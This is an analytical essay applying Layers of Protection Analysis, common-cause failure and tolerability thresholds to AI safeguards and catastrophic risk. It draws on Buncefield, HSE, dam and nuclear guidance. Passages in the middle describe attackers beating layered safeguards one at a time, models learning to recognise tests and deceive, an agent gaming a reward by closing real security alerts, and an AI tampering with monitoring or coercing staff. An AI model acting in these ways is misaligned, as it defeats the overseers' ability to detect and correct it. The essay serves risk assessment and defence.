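The weak point of the example is that it relies on the same few people to calculate the space, check the level, answer both alarms and watch the cameras for a spill. The task group notes that a major distraction could affect the whole site. If the chance of the float-switch alarm failing after the gauge alarm has failed to stop a transfer were 1 in 10 instead of about 1 in 60, the total would rise to 1 in 360,000 years and the depot would no longer pass.

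### What counts as a layer

The 2009 successor to that guidance, also called *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, gives credit only to safeguards that are effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer can stop the accident by itself, so it needs a way to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. An alarm alone is not a layer, because someone still has to decide how to respond and then act, for example by closing a valve.

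An independent layer shares nothing important with the initiating event or another layer. If two safeguards depend on the same sensor, valve or operator, the simplest rule is to count them as one. The guidance allows an ordinary control system to count as a layer when it shares some parts with the initiating event, but it caps the credit at a factor of 10 and requires evidence that the two are independent enough. Bridges and colleagues add that a team should never count the same work crew twice in one scenario.

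A layer is auditable only if someone can check that it still works as well as the calculation assumes. To follow the guidance, analysts work out how the layer's performance could get worse, what to check and how often, and how to confirm that people do the checks.

The team's estimate of how often a layer fails also has to include the ways that people or other equipment can disable it. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Several companies found that the valve itself failed 0.1% to 2% of the time. But 1% to 4% of the time, workers had left a nearby shut-off valve closed, which made the relief valve useless, even though a tag on the shut-off valve said it was sealed open. The committee writing the industry's guidebook therefore limited the credit to a factor of 10 until a site could show that its workers made this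 mistake less than once in 200 times, or installed something more reliable than a tag. An AI developer could have the same problem with a filter that performs well in tests but that an engineer has switched off for one large customer.

### What reviewers found after Buncefield

The regulator asked its laboratory to look at how companies were using LOPA in practice. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, collected 15 analyses of fuel tanks and examined seven in detail. The inputs varied enormously:

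| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year, all causes | 0.0002 | 12 |
| Chance that all the protection layers fail | 0.001 | 0.19 |

Some of this variation came from real differences in what the sites stored and how often they filled their tanks, but much of it came from the method. The analysis with the lowest initiating frequency covered 14 ethanol deliveries a year by ship. It multiplied a 1 in 1,000 chance that the ship carried too much fuel by a 1 in 1,000 chance that an inspector missed it and a 1 in 10 chance that the tank operator did too, which gave one dangerous delivery in about 700,000 years. Chambers and colleagues thought that breaking an event into so many supposedly separate parts made the frequency unrealistically low. The analysis with the highest frequency covered 192 transfers a year and used a systematic method for estimating human error,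 and the reviewers found most of its error rates reasonable.

All 15 analyses took numbers from the tables of an industry standard without enough justification. Several counted one fact more than once, for example by using a site's small workforce to justify both a low chance that anyone was nearby and a low chance of death. One company divided its estimated accident frequency by 5 for staff training and by another 2 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, although LOPA allows credit for neither. Together these made the accident look ten times rarer. Another company counted gas and liquid detectors that it had not yet installed, which lowered the estimated chance of missing a spill from 0.75 to 0.019 and made the site look 40 times safer. An AI team would make the same mistake if it took credit for a classifier due next quarter.

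Chambers and colleagues worked from the documents without visiting the sites, so they may have misjudged some details. They also found that most of the consultants who wrote the analyses had recommended better overfill protection anyway. The decisions were therefore sounder than the numbers used to support them, but only one of the 15 analyses included a test of whether changing an input would change its conclusion.

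Many of the same faults persisted after better guidance came out in 2009. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes the second round of analyses, which companies submitted after that guidance. One engineer did not know where the company's error rates came from, only that the company had always used them. Some analyses took the chance of ignition from data on blowouts at offshore platforms, which have little in common with a cloud of petrol vapour drifting across a depot.

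Bridges and colleagues report that when the calculated frequency is too high, some analysts "cook" the numbers by adding conditional modifiers until it is low enough. The best protection is to write down every layer and modifier, with reasons, before anyone calculates the frequency.

Even with careful arithmetic, analysts would not have predicted the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Before it happened, most believed that petrol spilled in the open would burn in a pool and not explode, so they would have put the scenario in too low a severity band and judged the safeguards adequate.

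### AI safeguards as layers

A developer with refusal training, filters, account checks and monitoring has four safeguards, but not necessarily four layers.

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, and filters are separate programs that block dangerous inputs or outputs. Both can detect a problem and act on it in time. Account checks can work alone if they keep the criminal group from getting any access. Monitoring counts as a layer only if someone can intervene before the harm happens. If staff read Saturday's logs on Monday, they may catch a group slowly planning an attack, but not an agent that can break into a hospital in an hour. Outside testers have found gaps in at least one leading developer's monitoring, so the team should confirm that the monitoring covers the activity in the scenario.

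Independence is harder to establish. A disguised request may fool both the model and its input filter, especially if the developer built the filter from the same model or trained it on the same examples. The team can measure how often both fail together by testing the filter on attacks that the model failed to refuse. Suppose the model fails to refuse 100 of 1,000 attacks, and the filter, tested separately, also misses 100. If the two are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both, for a combined credit of 100. But if the filter misses 40 of the 100 attacks that the model failed to refuse, the combined failure probability is 0.04 and the credit is only 25.

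A safeguard needs about 30 independent trials with no failures to justify a credit of 10. By the rule of three, that result gives the team 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1. If the safeguard fails once, the team needs 46 trials in total for the same credit. A credit of 100 requires about 300 trials with no failures.

A trial here is a whole campaign, not a single prompt. Testers with the same skills, time and budget as the group in the scenario work until they succeed or give up.

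| Safeguard | What could justify a credit of 10 | What a credit of 100 would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 30 failed campaigns against the version in use, with the other safeguards off | 300 failed campaigns, and new ones after each update |
| Input and output filters | 30 failed campaigns by testers who can already get past the refusals | 300 failed campaigns, and daily checks that the filters are on for every customer |
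| Account checks | 30 failed attempts to get and keep access with false, borrowed or stolen identities | 300 failed attempts, including through resellers and companies that build on the model |
| Monitoring and response | 30 unannounced drills in which staff stop the testers in time | 300 successful drills, including nights, holidays and busy periods |
| Screening of DNA orders | 30 test orders by people who look for the weakest supplier, all blocked | 300 blocked orders, and evidence that no supplier in reach skips the screening |

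A developer could plausibly run 30 campaigns, but 300 would be very expensive, and the next model update might make the results obsolete. A team can therefore defend a credit of at most 10 for most AI safeguards. Without evidence from such campaigns, the credit should be 1, which leaves the estimated frequency unchanged.

The last row is an example of a barrier outside the developer. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. Different people run this screening on different computers, so a trick that defeats the model's refusals does not affect it. The credit given to this barrier should not be based on the average supplier's performance, because a group may know which suppliers don't screen. If nine suppliers in ten screen perfectly and the tenth does not screen at all, a customer who picks at random gets through 1 time in 10,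 while a group that knows which one to choose gets through every time. The barrier is also less independent if the model can advise the group on how to avoid it.

A safeguard's credit depends on the scenario. Account checks do nothing against an agent that escapes from the developer's test environment. If a model's weights are public, users can run it without the developer's filters, accounts or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing, so none of the developer's four safeguards should get credit.

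### When layers fail together

Suppose that a scenario has three layers and that each fails 1 time in 10. If they are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a common cause that disables all three. The chance that all three fail is then

0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.01 + 0.0007 ≈ 0.011.

The harm is 11 times as frequent as the team thought, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Adding layers with the same weakness hardly helps, since even ten such layers would leave a failure probability of 0.01.

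Common causes at an AI company could include thieves stealing the weights, an employee with wide access turning off several safeguards, or engineers disabling all the filters to end an outage. The most useful extra layer is one that these events would not affect, even if it is mediocre. In this example, an outside barrier that fails half the time halves the total, while a fourth internal layer that fails 1 time in 10 cuts it by only about 6%.

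LOPA has no standard way to handle such dependence. Bridges and colleagues say that when layers are not independent, analysts cannot use the method and need fault trees or event trees instead. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends fault trees when the dependence is too strong to ignore, but notes that they require special software and expertise. For a quick screening, it is simpler to treat dependent safeguards as one layer and test them together. A developer that runs 30 campaigns against the whole set of refusals and filters can claim a credit of 10 for the set without knowing how its parts interact.

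Dependence also affects the uncertainty about the numbers. Suppose that the team's best estimate for each of three layers is 0.1, but that the true value could be higher or lower, with a 5% chance that it is above 0.3. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of factors of ten, the results are:

| | Errors separate | Errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that all three fail | 0.001 | 0.001 |
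| Average | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 5% chance that it is above | 0.007 | 0.027 |

As with frequency estimates, errors partly cancel only if they are separate. The average is about 7 times the median when errors are shared, compared with 2 times when they are separate. Errors are likely to be shared when the same people estimate every layer.

A computer simulation can hide this problem. A team can combine many scenarios in a bow-tie diagram, which HSE describes as having the dangerous event in the middle, its causes and their barriers on the left, and its possible outcomes on the right. Suppose the team draws one for loss of control over an AI system, with six causes. It gives each cause a probability of 10% to 20% over some period, and three barriers that each fail 40% to 60% of the time. If the simulation draws every number independently, the total chance of losing control is between about 10%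 and 13% in nine runs out of ten. If all the numbers are high together or low together, the range is 6% to 20%. The narrower range suggests more certainty than the team has, because it comes entirely from assuming that the errors are independent.

### Attackers who can try again

Safeguards against attackers differ from safeguards against faulty gauges because attackers can keep trying. If a safeguard fails 1 time in 100 and attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

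Adding layers may reduce risk less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates. With three layers that each fail 1 time in 10, an attacker who has to beat all of them at once needs about 1,000 attempts on average. But an attacker who can see which layer blocked each attempt can find a trick that beats the refusals, keep it while working on the filter, and so on. This takes about 10 attempts per layer, or 30 in all. A developer can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocked the request.

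Limiting the number of attempts also helps. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker who has to beat all three layers at once has a 1% chance per account. With 100 accounts, the chance of at least one success is back to 63%. Account checks therefore work partly by limiting attempts, and a team that also gives them full credit as a separate layer may be counting them twice.

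Once attackers share a trick that works, the safeguard's failure probability jumps to nearly 1 until the developer fixes the problem. Suppose attackers find such a trick four times a year and each fix takes two weeks. The safeguard then doesn't work for 8 weeks out of 52. Its failure probability is therefore about 15% against a criminal who tries once on a random day, but close to 100% against one who waits for the next trick.

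*Cyber LOPA* (2020) adapts the method to attacks on industrial plants. Because an attack can disable both a plant's control system and its safety shutdown system, the paper calculates the chance that the two fail together, but it still assumes that the other layers are independent of them. It also requires attack probabilities, which are harder to estimate than a valve's failure rate. For AI misuse, the team should estimate the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, as in the tests above, and give the estimate an expiry date.

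### Failures that nobody notices

The Buncefield switch was broken before the tank overflowed, but nobody knew because nobody had needed it. Engineers call this a hidden failure. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, compares it to a flat spare tyre. A driver notices and fixes a flat tyre on the road, which is an evident failure, but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed.

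Most safeguards fail in the hidden way, so their failure probability depends on how often someone tests them. If a safeguard breaks without warning λ times a year, and the team tests and repairs it every T years, it is out of order for about half of the interval in which it breaks. For small values,

p ≈ λT/2.

The float-switch alarm in the tank example had a failure probability of 0.007, not counting the operators, and a full test every six months. By this formula, the alarm breaks about once in 36 years. If the depot tested it only every five years, the failure probability would be ten times as high.

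AI safeguards probably break more often, because developers keep changing the software around them. Suppose updates accidentally disable an otherwise perfect filter twice a year. Monthly tests would then justify a credit of only 12, weekly tests about 50, and daily tests about 360. Automatic tests can be very cheap, so testing more often is one of the easiest ways to earn more credit.

The misconfigured test setup behind the 2026 incidents at Anthropic was a hidden failure of a containment layer, and the developer found it only by reviewing old records. A simple program that tried to reach the internet before each test would have revealed it.

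Training can also hide failures that were previously evident. Developers sometimes test a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If it does, the test has revealed a problem. But the MIRI essay argues that training the model to pass such tests may also teach it to recognise tests and deceive more skilfully, so it might look safer without being safer. Tests that justify a credit should therefore be separate from any that the developer trains on, and the team should be suspicious of a sudden improvement in scores that follows training on similar tests.

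Ordinary records can also reveal hidden failures. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever a company finds a layer out of order or only the last one or two layers prevent an accident. They think companies should record 20 to 100 near misses for every accident, but put the industry's actual ratio at about 2. An AI developer could log each case in which a dangerous request got past the refusals and only a later safeguard stopped it. After a year, it could compare its measured failure rate with the one in its LOPA, though the log would include only the failures that a later safeguard caught.

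### Accidents in which nothing breaks

According to Purdue University course slides, LOPA assumes that most major accidents come from a chain of failures that starts with an initiating event, and that no accident happens if any one layer works as intended.

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, rejects this picture for complex systems that depend on software. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, and accidents as what happens when the people and machines meant to keep it within safe limits lose control of it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They say that traditional methods work well when accidents come from broken parts and the system's behaviour is mostly predictable. AI systems, however, learn and adapt, and can cause harm even when every part works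 as designed.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sort security alerts and rewards it for reducing false alarms. The agent learns to close doubtful alerts. The security manager sees fewer alerts and moves half of the staff to other work. The agent then starts closing real alerts too, and too few people are left to notice. No single component failed, so a LOPA would still give the monitoring a credit of 10.

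Unlike a tank, which cannot change the alarm that guards it, an AI system may be able to change the people and institutions that oversee it. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book, lists ways it could do so, including tampering with monitoring, persuading or coercing staff, and influencing politicians and courts. The essay also points out that when AI takes over research work, fewer employees are left to object or blow the whistle. The initiating event and the failure of several layers would then have the same cause.

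Defenders of LOPA can reply that it is only a first sort. Bridges and colleagues treat its results as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They expected analysts to use it on 1% to 5% of the scenarios from a hazard review, mostly those that confused the review team. They think companies that use it on every scenario waste effort that could go into finding new ones. Leveson's method, systems-theoretic process analysis, cannot replace LOPA because it does not produce a frequency, so a team cannot use it alone to rank fifty scenarios. Barrett and colleagues have so far worked out only a simple case, leaving systems with several AI agents, or AI that modifies itself, for later.

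The reply works for scenarios already on the list. The team can give no credit to a safeguard that depends on people or systems the AI can influence, then check whether the scenario still passes. But no sorting method can help with an interaction that nobody wrote down, so a team should map the whole system at least once before multiplying any numbers, and add what it finds to the list.

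## Choosing the thresholds

Once a team has given credit for safeguards and estimated each scenario's severity and frequency, it needs thresholds to decide what to do about each one. It should choose them before it sees the estimates, when it is less tempted to adjust them to suit the results. The main threshold is the tolerability line, the highest frequency that the organisation accepts for each severity. The organisation must reduce any risk above this line. A second, lower threshold is the frequency below which the team can set a scenario aside. The last threshold is a number of deaths. If a scenario could kill more people than this, a low estimated frequency is not enough reason to set it aside.

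### The gap between the line and the cut-off

A scenario just below the line has not clearly passed. Suppose that the 90% range for each estimate runs from a tenth of the best estimate to ten times it, and that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of factors of ten:

| Best estimate | Chance that the true frequency is above the line |
|---|---|
| At the line | 50% |
| A tenth of the line | 5% |
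| A hundredth of the line | 0.05% |

The risks from separate scenarios also add up. If a team sets aside ten scenarios that are each at a tenth of the line, their total is at the line. The cut-off therefore needs to be at least a factor of ten below the line, and a factor of 100 below it for a team with a hundred scenarios. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened at Oxford, recommends safety buffers for the same reason, with larger buffers where measurement is poor or the possible harm is severe.

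British practice has a similar gap between the upper and lower thresholds. For a member of the public, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and treats 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, also set the lower boundary at one hundredth of the upper one.

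A company whose risk falls between the two boundaries must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It has to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that companies near the upper boundary should pay up to ten times the value of the benefit. A measure that prevents an average of 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years would be worth £330,000, so a company near the upper boundary might have to spend up to £3.3 million on it.

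### How other industries chose their numbers

HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a political decision about industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the risk from the plants, and after some improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

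The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) for dams start from the average American's risk of dying of any cause, about 0.9% per year. The Bureau says a dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year adds little to that risk, even for someone living below it. That is its limit for dams whose failure would kill up to 10 people. Above 10 deaths, the limit falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, to 1 in 100,000 for 100 deaths and a minimum of 1 in a million for 1,000 or more. The Bureau reasons that below 1 in a million, money would do more good at another dam. For 50 deaths, its limit is 1 in 50,000, ten times as strict as HSE's.

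Other dam authorities set a minimum threshold because engineers can't reliably achieve or estimate lower risks. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) reports that Australia's committee on large dams raised its minimum from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 in 2003, as the lowest risk anyone could realistically assure. The dam regulator in New South Wales had little confidence in any estimate below 1 in 100,000, so it weighs cases with more than 1,000 possible deaths individually.

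The Australian committee also sets limits ten times as strict for new dams as for existing ones, which are expensive to fix. An unreleased AI model is more like a new dam, since the developer can still change it or hold it back. The Canvey Island figure, which ministers accepted for existing plants, is therefore probably too lenient for an unreleased model.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep a neighbour's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident below 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. About 50 in 100,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the limit is 1 in 2 million a year. Showing that a reactor meets this limit requires a model of everything from a broken pump to the wind direction. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* explains that the NRC therefore used the results of several such models to derive goals that are easier to check.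 The best known is that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

The regulator's advisers proposed that number in 1980 as a goal for the frequency of large-scale fuel melting. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, they doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, because of sabotage, earthquakes and several things failing at once. They therefore proposed a separate limit on how often a melted core releases a lot of radioactive material.

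### Curves of frequency against deaths

A team that has set a limit for 50 deaths still needs limits for 5 and 5,000. Engineers therefore draw a line on a graph with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and frequency up the side, both in steps of a factor of ten. An f-N plot, which US dam engineers use, shows each way a dam could fail as a separate point. An F-N curve shows how often to expect N *or more* deaths from any cause. Analysts build the curve by adding up the frequencies of all outcomes with at least N deaths (Evans and Høj, 2023, *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*).

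The limit is usually a straight line,

F(N) = C / N^α,

where C is the highest acceptable frequency for one or more deaths and α is the steepness. On the graph, the line has a slope of −α. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, so the line allows the same expected number of deaths at every severity. With a slope of −2, it must be 100 times as rare.

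The withdrawn HSE guidance assumed a slope of −1 through the 50-death figure, which gives F(N) = 0.01/N. The earlier example of attacks on electricity grids, with three possible outcomes, is far above this line:

| At least this many deaths | Frequency of the attacks | Highest frequency allowed | Times over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 200 |
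| 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 million | 2,000 |

The rarest outcome breaks the limit by the widest margin.

The slope matters more as the death toll rises. *Flood risk evaluation* gives the Dutch limit for an industrial installation as C = 1 in 1,000 with a slope of −2. For 1,000 deaths, that limit allows 1 in a billion per year, while HSE's line allows 1 in 100,000.

One argument for a steep slope is that people react much more strongly to one large disaster than to many small accidents. The Bureau of Reclamation points out that more than 100 people may die in separate crashes on US roads in a day without most people hearing about it, but a plane crash that killed as many would be international news. A large disaster can also destroy the hospitals and governments that would have helped the survivors. The argument against a steep slope is that 100 accidents with one death each kill as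 many people as one accident with 100 deaths. HSE came to prefer the expected number of deaths after research questioned giving extra weight to large accidents. The NRC's advisers proposed a small extra weight in 1980, raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths counted as about 4,000.

A line of this kind can also reject the safer of two systems. Suppose system A has only one possible accident, which kills 50 people once in 4,000 years. It averages 0.0125 deaths a year and fails HSE's limit. System B has accidents that kill 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people, each just frequent enough to touch the line. It averages 0.037 deaths a year, about three times as many, but passes. A team should therefore check the expected number of deaths a year as well as the curve.

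### Extending the line to 8 billion deaths

Since some AI scenarios could kill everyone, it is natural to ask what these limits would allow for human extinction. With a slope of −1, HSE's figure becomes

(1/5,000) × (50 / 8 billion) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year.

With a slope of −2, the ratio of deaths is squared:

(1/5,000) × (50 / 8 billion)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹ per year.

| Rule | Highest frequency for 8 billion deaths |
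|---|---|
| US dam guidelines, with their minimum | 1 in a million |
| HSE's figure, slope −1 | 1 in 800 billion, or about 1 in 10¹² |
| HSE's figure, slope −2 | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

No estimate could show that an AI developer meets either of the lower limits. Under the rule of three, a record could show that a frequency is below 1 in 800 billion only after 2.4 trillion years without the event, which is more than 100 times the age of the universe. An argument can't show it either, because the chance of an error in the reasoning is far greater than the limit. An estimate could only show that a developer fails. An organisation that took these limits literally would have to stop any activity for which someone could tell a coherent story ending in extinction.

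The extrapolation also applies one judgement about a group of plants on the Thames to a disaster 160 million times as large. It includes only people alive now, and a limit that also included future generations would be lower still. The minimum in the dam guidelines avoids absurdly small numbers, but it is the same for 1,000 deaths as for 8 billion. The Bureau of Reclamation did not intend that, and wants any dam that could cause extreme loss of life to get more scrutiny than a check against the numbers.

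### Where to stop relying on frequency

A severity threshold works better than a frequency limit so low that evidence can't show whether a scenario meets it. HSE likewise recognises that some consequences are too extreme for society to accept, however unlikely they are. A team can set the threshold at the severity where its frequency cut-off falls below any frequency it could support with evidence.

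For example, suppose that one developer adopts HSE's line with a slope of −1, a cut-off ten times lower, and 1 in a million per year as the lowest frequency it is willing to rely on. Reading the line at the upper end of each severity band gives:

| Deaths | Tolerability line | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
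| Over 1,000 | 1 in a million, falling with severity | None |

The severity threshold is then 1,000 deaths, also the number at which New South Wales begins to treat dams individually. To set aside a more severe scenario, the developer needs another reason, such as a physical limit that keeps the death toll lower than the team first thought.

The grid scenario, with 10 to 100 deaths, has a middle estimate of 1 in 100 per year before safeguards. It needs safeguards with a combined credit of 100 to reach the line, and 1,000 to reach the cut-off. On the risk matrix, every cell at level 6 or above is over the line, every cell at level 4 or below is under it, and level 5 contains some scenarios on each side.

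The drawback is that many of the AI scenarios people worry about would kill more than 1,000 people, so the team can't use frequency to shorten that part of its list. It can save some effort by assessing similar scenarios together. Raising the threshold to a million deaths would shorten the list further, but the cut-off would have to drop to 1 in a billion, which nobody could support.

### Thresholds proposed for AI

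At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have worked on such intolerable-risk thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. It finds that most thresholds still describe what a model can do or use words without numbers. "Meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons is the right thing to worry about, but two assessors could disagree about whether a model provides it.

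*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework described dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make and use a weapon of mass destruction, but did not state how much risk the company would accept. The reviewers wanted a maximum level of risk for each area, ideally given as a probability and an amount of harm.

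SaferAI, the research organisation behind the malware pilot, has proposed a way to do this. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, which is equivalent to a line with a slope of −1. For harms that are hard to measure, it proposes quantifying only the probability, as in "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit is about 500 times HSE's limit for 50 deaths, although damage to infrastructure need not kill anyone.

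Caputo and colleagues would sort models into tiers by expected harm and fix the precautions for each tier in advance. They prefer numbers for risks, such as cyberattacks, that resemble ones other industries already measure. Where numbers would be too uncertain, they would use representative scenarios, and where scenarios also fail, they would use the models' abilities. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Order-of-magnitude screening could not reliably distinguish these probabilities, so its tiers need to be at least a factor of ten wide.

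### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Most developers use capability thresholds because they can test what a model does, while any estimate of risk also depends on what criminals and victims do, and on chance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a compromise in which a company first decides how much risk it accepts, then analyzes how harm would occur to identify which capabilities would push risk above that limit, and then relies mainly on tests of those capabilities.

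Suppose that the limit for a cyberattack with at least 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000 per year, that five criminal groups a year try one, and that 1 in 500 successful attacks kills that many people. If each group succeeds with probability *p*, then

5 × p × (1/500) ≤ 1/5,000, so p ≤ 0.02.

The capability threshold is the test result at which experts would give a group a 2% chance of success. If safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, the threshold rises to the result at which experts would give a 20% chance. In the terms Campos and colleagues use, any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required strength of the safeguards determine the third. They want a developer to pause development if it can't make its safeguards strong enough. Since a developer can rarely justify a credit above 10 for an AI safeguard, one with a single such layer would have to pause when the experts' estimate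 reaches 20%.

The result depends on a guess about the number of groups. With 50 groups instead of five, the threshold without safeguards drops to 0.2%. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. Going over a risk threshold might require a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of automatically blocking a release.

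The core damage limit is a good precedent for this approach, since engineers also use it in place of an estimate of harm. But the limit came from models of what happens after the core melts. Without similar models for AI, a company can easily set its hacking threshold at a much higher level of risk than its biology threshold and not notice. Caputo and colleagues add that tests can miss a danger when an AI model is weak in one area but dangerously strong in another.

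Risk thresholds encourage low estimates. A company that has to keep its risk below 1 in 5,000 has a strong incentive to estimate it at 1 in 6,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to different assessors, so that no single assessor can steer the result. Fixing the threshold in advance at least stops the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

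### Compton's 3 in a million

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. In an essay for MIRI, a former ExxonMobil engineer compares this limit with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit.

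The essay acknowledges that the comparison is rough. The survey covers all of AI rather than one project in one year, and the comparison leaves out the benefits. Correcting for the survey's broader scope doesn't close the gap. If the 5% is spread evenly over a century and ten developers, each developer's share is 1 in 20,000 per year, still 17 times Compton's limit for the entire project.

Compton's number was a limit, and physicists could check the danger against it with equations they understood well, whereas the survey result is an average of opinions about a technology nobody has built yet. The survey result could easily be too low, or too high by a factor of 100, but even a hundredth of 5% is more than 100 times Compton's limit.

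Compton's choice doesn't show that a risk of 3 in a million was acceptable. With today's population, that risk would mean 24,000 expected deaths, and almost none of the people at risk knew about the decision. His choice is useful mainly as an example of someone with influence over a dangerous project naming a number at which they would stop. The essay's author knows of no major AI company that has published even an estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

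For comparison, the author estimates that well-run refineries routinely accept, at most, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and choose to go.

### Counting the benefits

People accept many risks because they get something in return. HSE gives the example of electricity, which kills about one person in a million each year in Britain but saves many more by powering homes and hospitals. A threshold set without counting these benefits would be too strict. A threshold for AI could be too strict for the same reason if AI speeds up medical research.

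Benefits can change a threshold enormously. Suppose that a model would save a million lives a year and that the only danger is a small chance of killing all 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the expected deaths equal the lives saved when the frequency of extinction is

1 million / 8 billion = 1 in 8,000 per year.

This is 100 million times the limit from HSE's figure with a slope of −1. Someone who also counted future generations would need a far lower threshold, so much of the disagreement about extinction thresholds is about ethics.

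The calculation also overstates the benefit if the choice is between releasing a model now and releasing a safer one later. In this example, a six-month delay would result in half a million more deaths, rather than a million for every year of the model's use. If another company's model could save most of the same people, the delay would result in even fewer deaths.

Measuring the benefits is hard too. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators took the ratio of benefit to risk in aviation, using companies' revenue to measure the benefit, and applied it to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company that made it possible. Caputo and colleagues think thresholds should eventually account for benefits, but should focus on harm until someone can measure both. A screening is clearest if it leaves benefits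 out of the frequency and severity estimates and lets decision-makers weigh them openly. Otherwise, an optimistic forecast of medical benefits could make a poor safeguard look acceptable.

### Dividing a limit among scenarios and developers

HSE's limit applies to one site, and AI has no obvious equivalent. If each of ten developers may cause an accident with 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, the industry may cause one every 500 years. If the limit applies to the whole industry, each developer's share is much smaller:

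| Step | Highest frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Whole industry | 1 in 5,000 |
| After keeping half in reserve for scenarios nobody has listed | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each of ten developers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each of a developer's 20 scenarios | 1 in 2 million |
| Cut-off for each scenario, a tenth of its limit | 1 in 20 million |

The bottom rows are too low for any team to check. It is better to stop at the developer's share and compare it with the summed risk of all the developer's scenarios. According to Koessler and colleagues, US regulators made a similar change for rocket launches, replacing separate risk limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

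A combined limit also lets a developer reduce risk where that is cheapest. Suppose two scenarios each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and the limit for both together is 1.5 in 10,000. Halving either frequency is enough. With separate limits of 0.75 in 10,000, the developer would have to pay to reduce both. Caputo and colleagues describe a similar "risk budget", in which companies choose their own safety measures and auditors check the result. They note that a regulator might still want to require some measures regardless of cost, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

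Dividing the total among developers is harder. Equal shares would let a company double its allowance by splitting in two. Shares based on the number of users would favour the largest companies, though a small company's model could be just as dangerous. Everyone bears the combined extinction risk from all developers. If ten developers each accepted Compton's 3 in a million every year, the world would face an extinction risk of about 0.3% per century.

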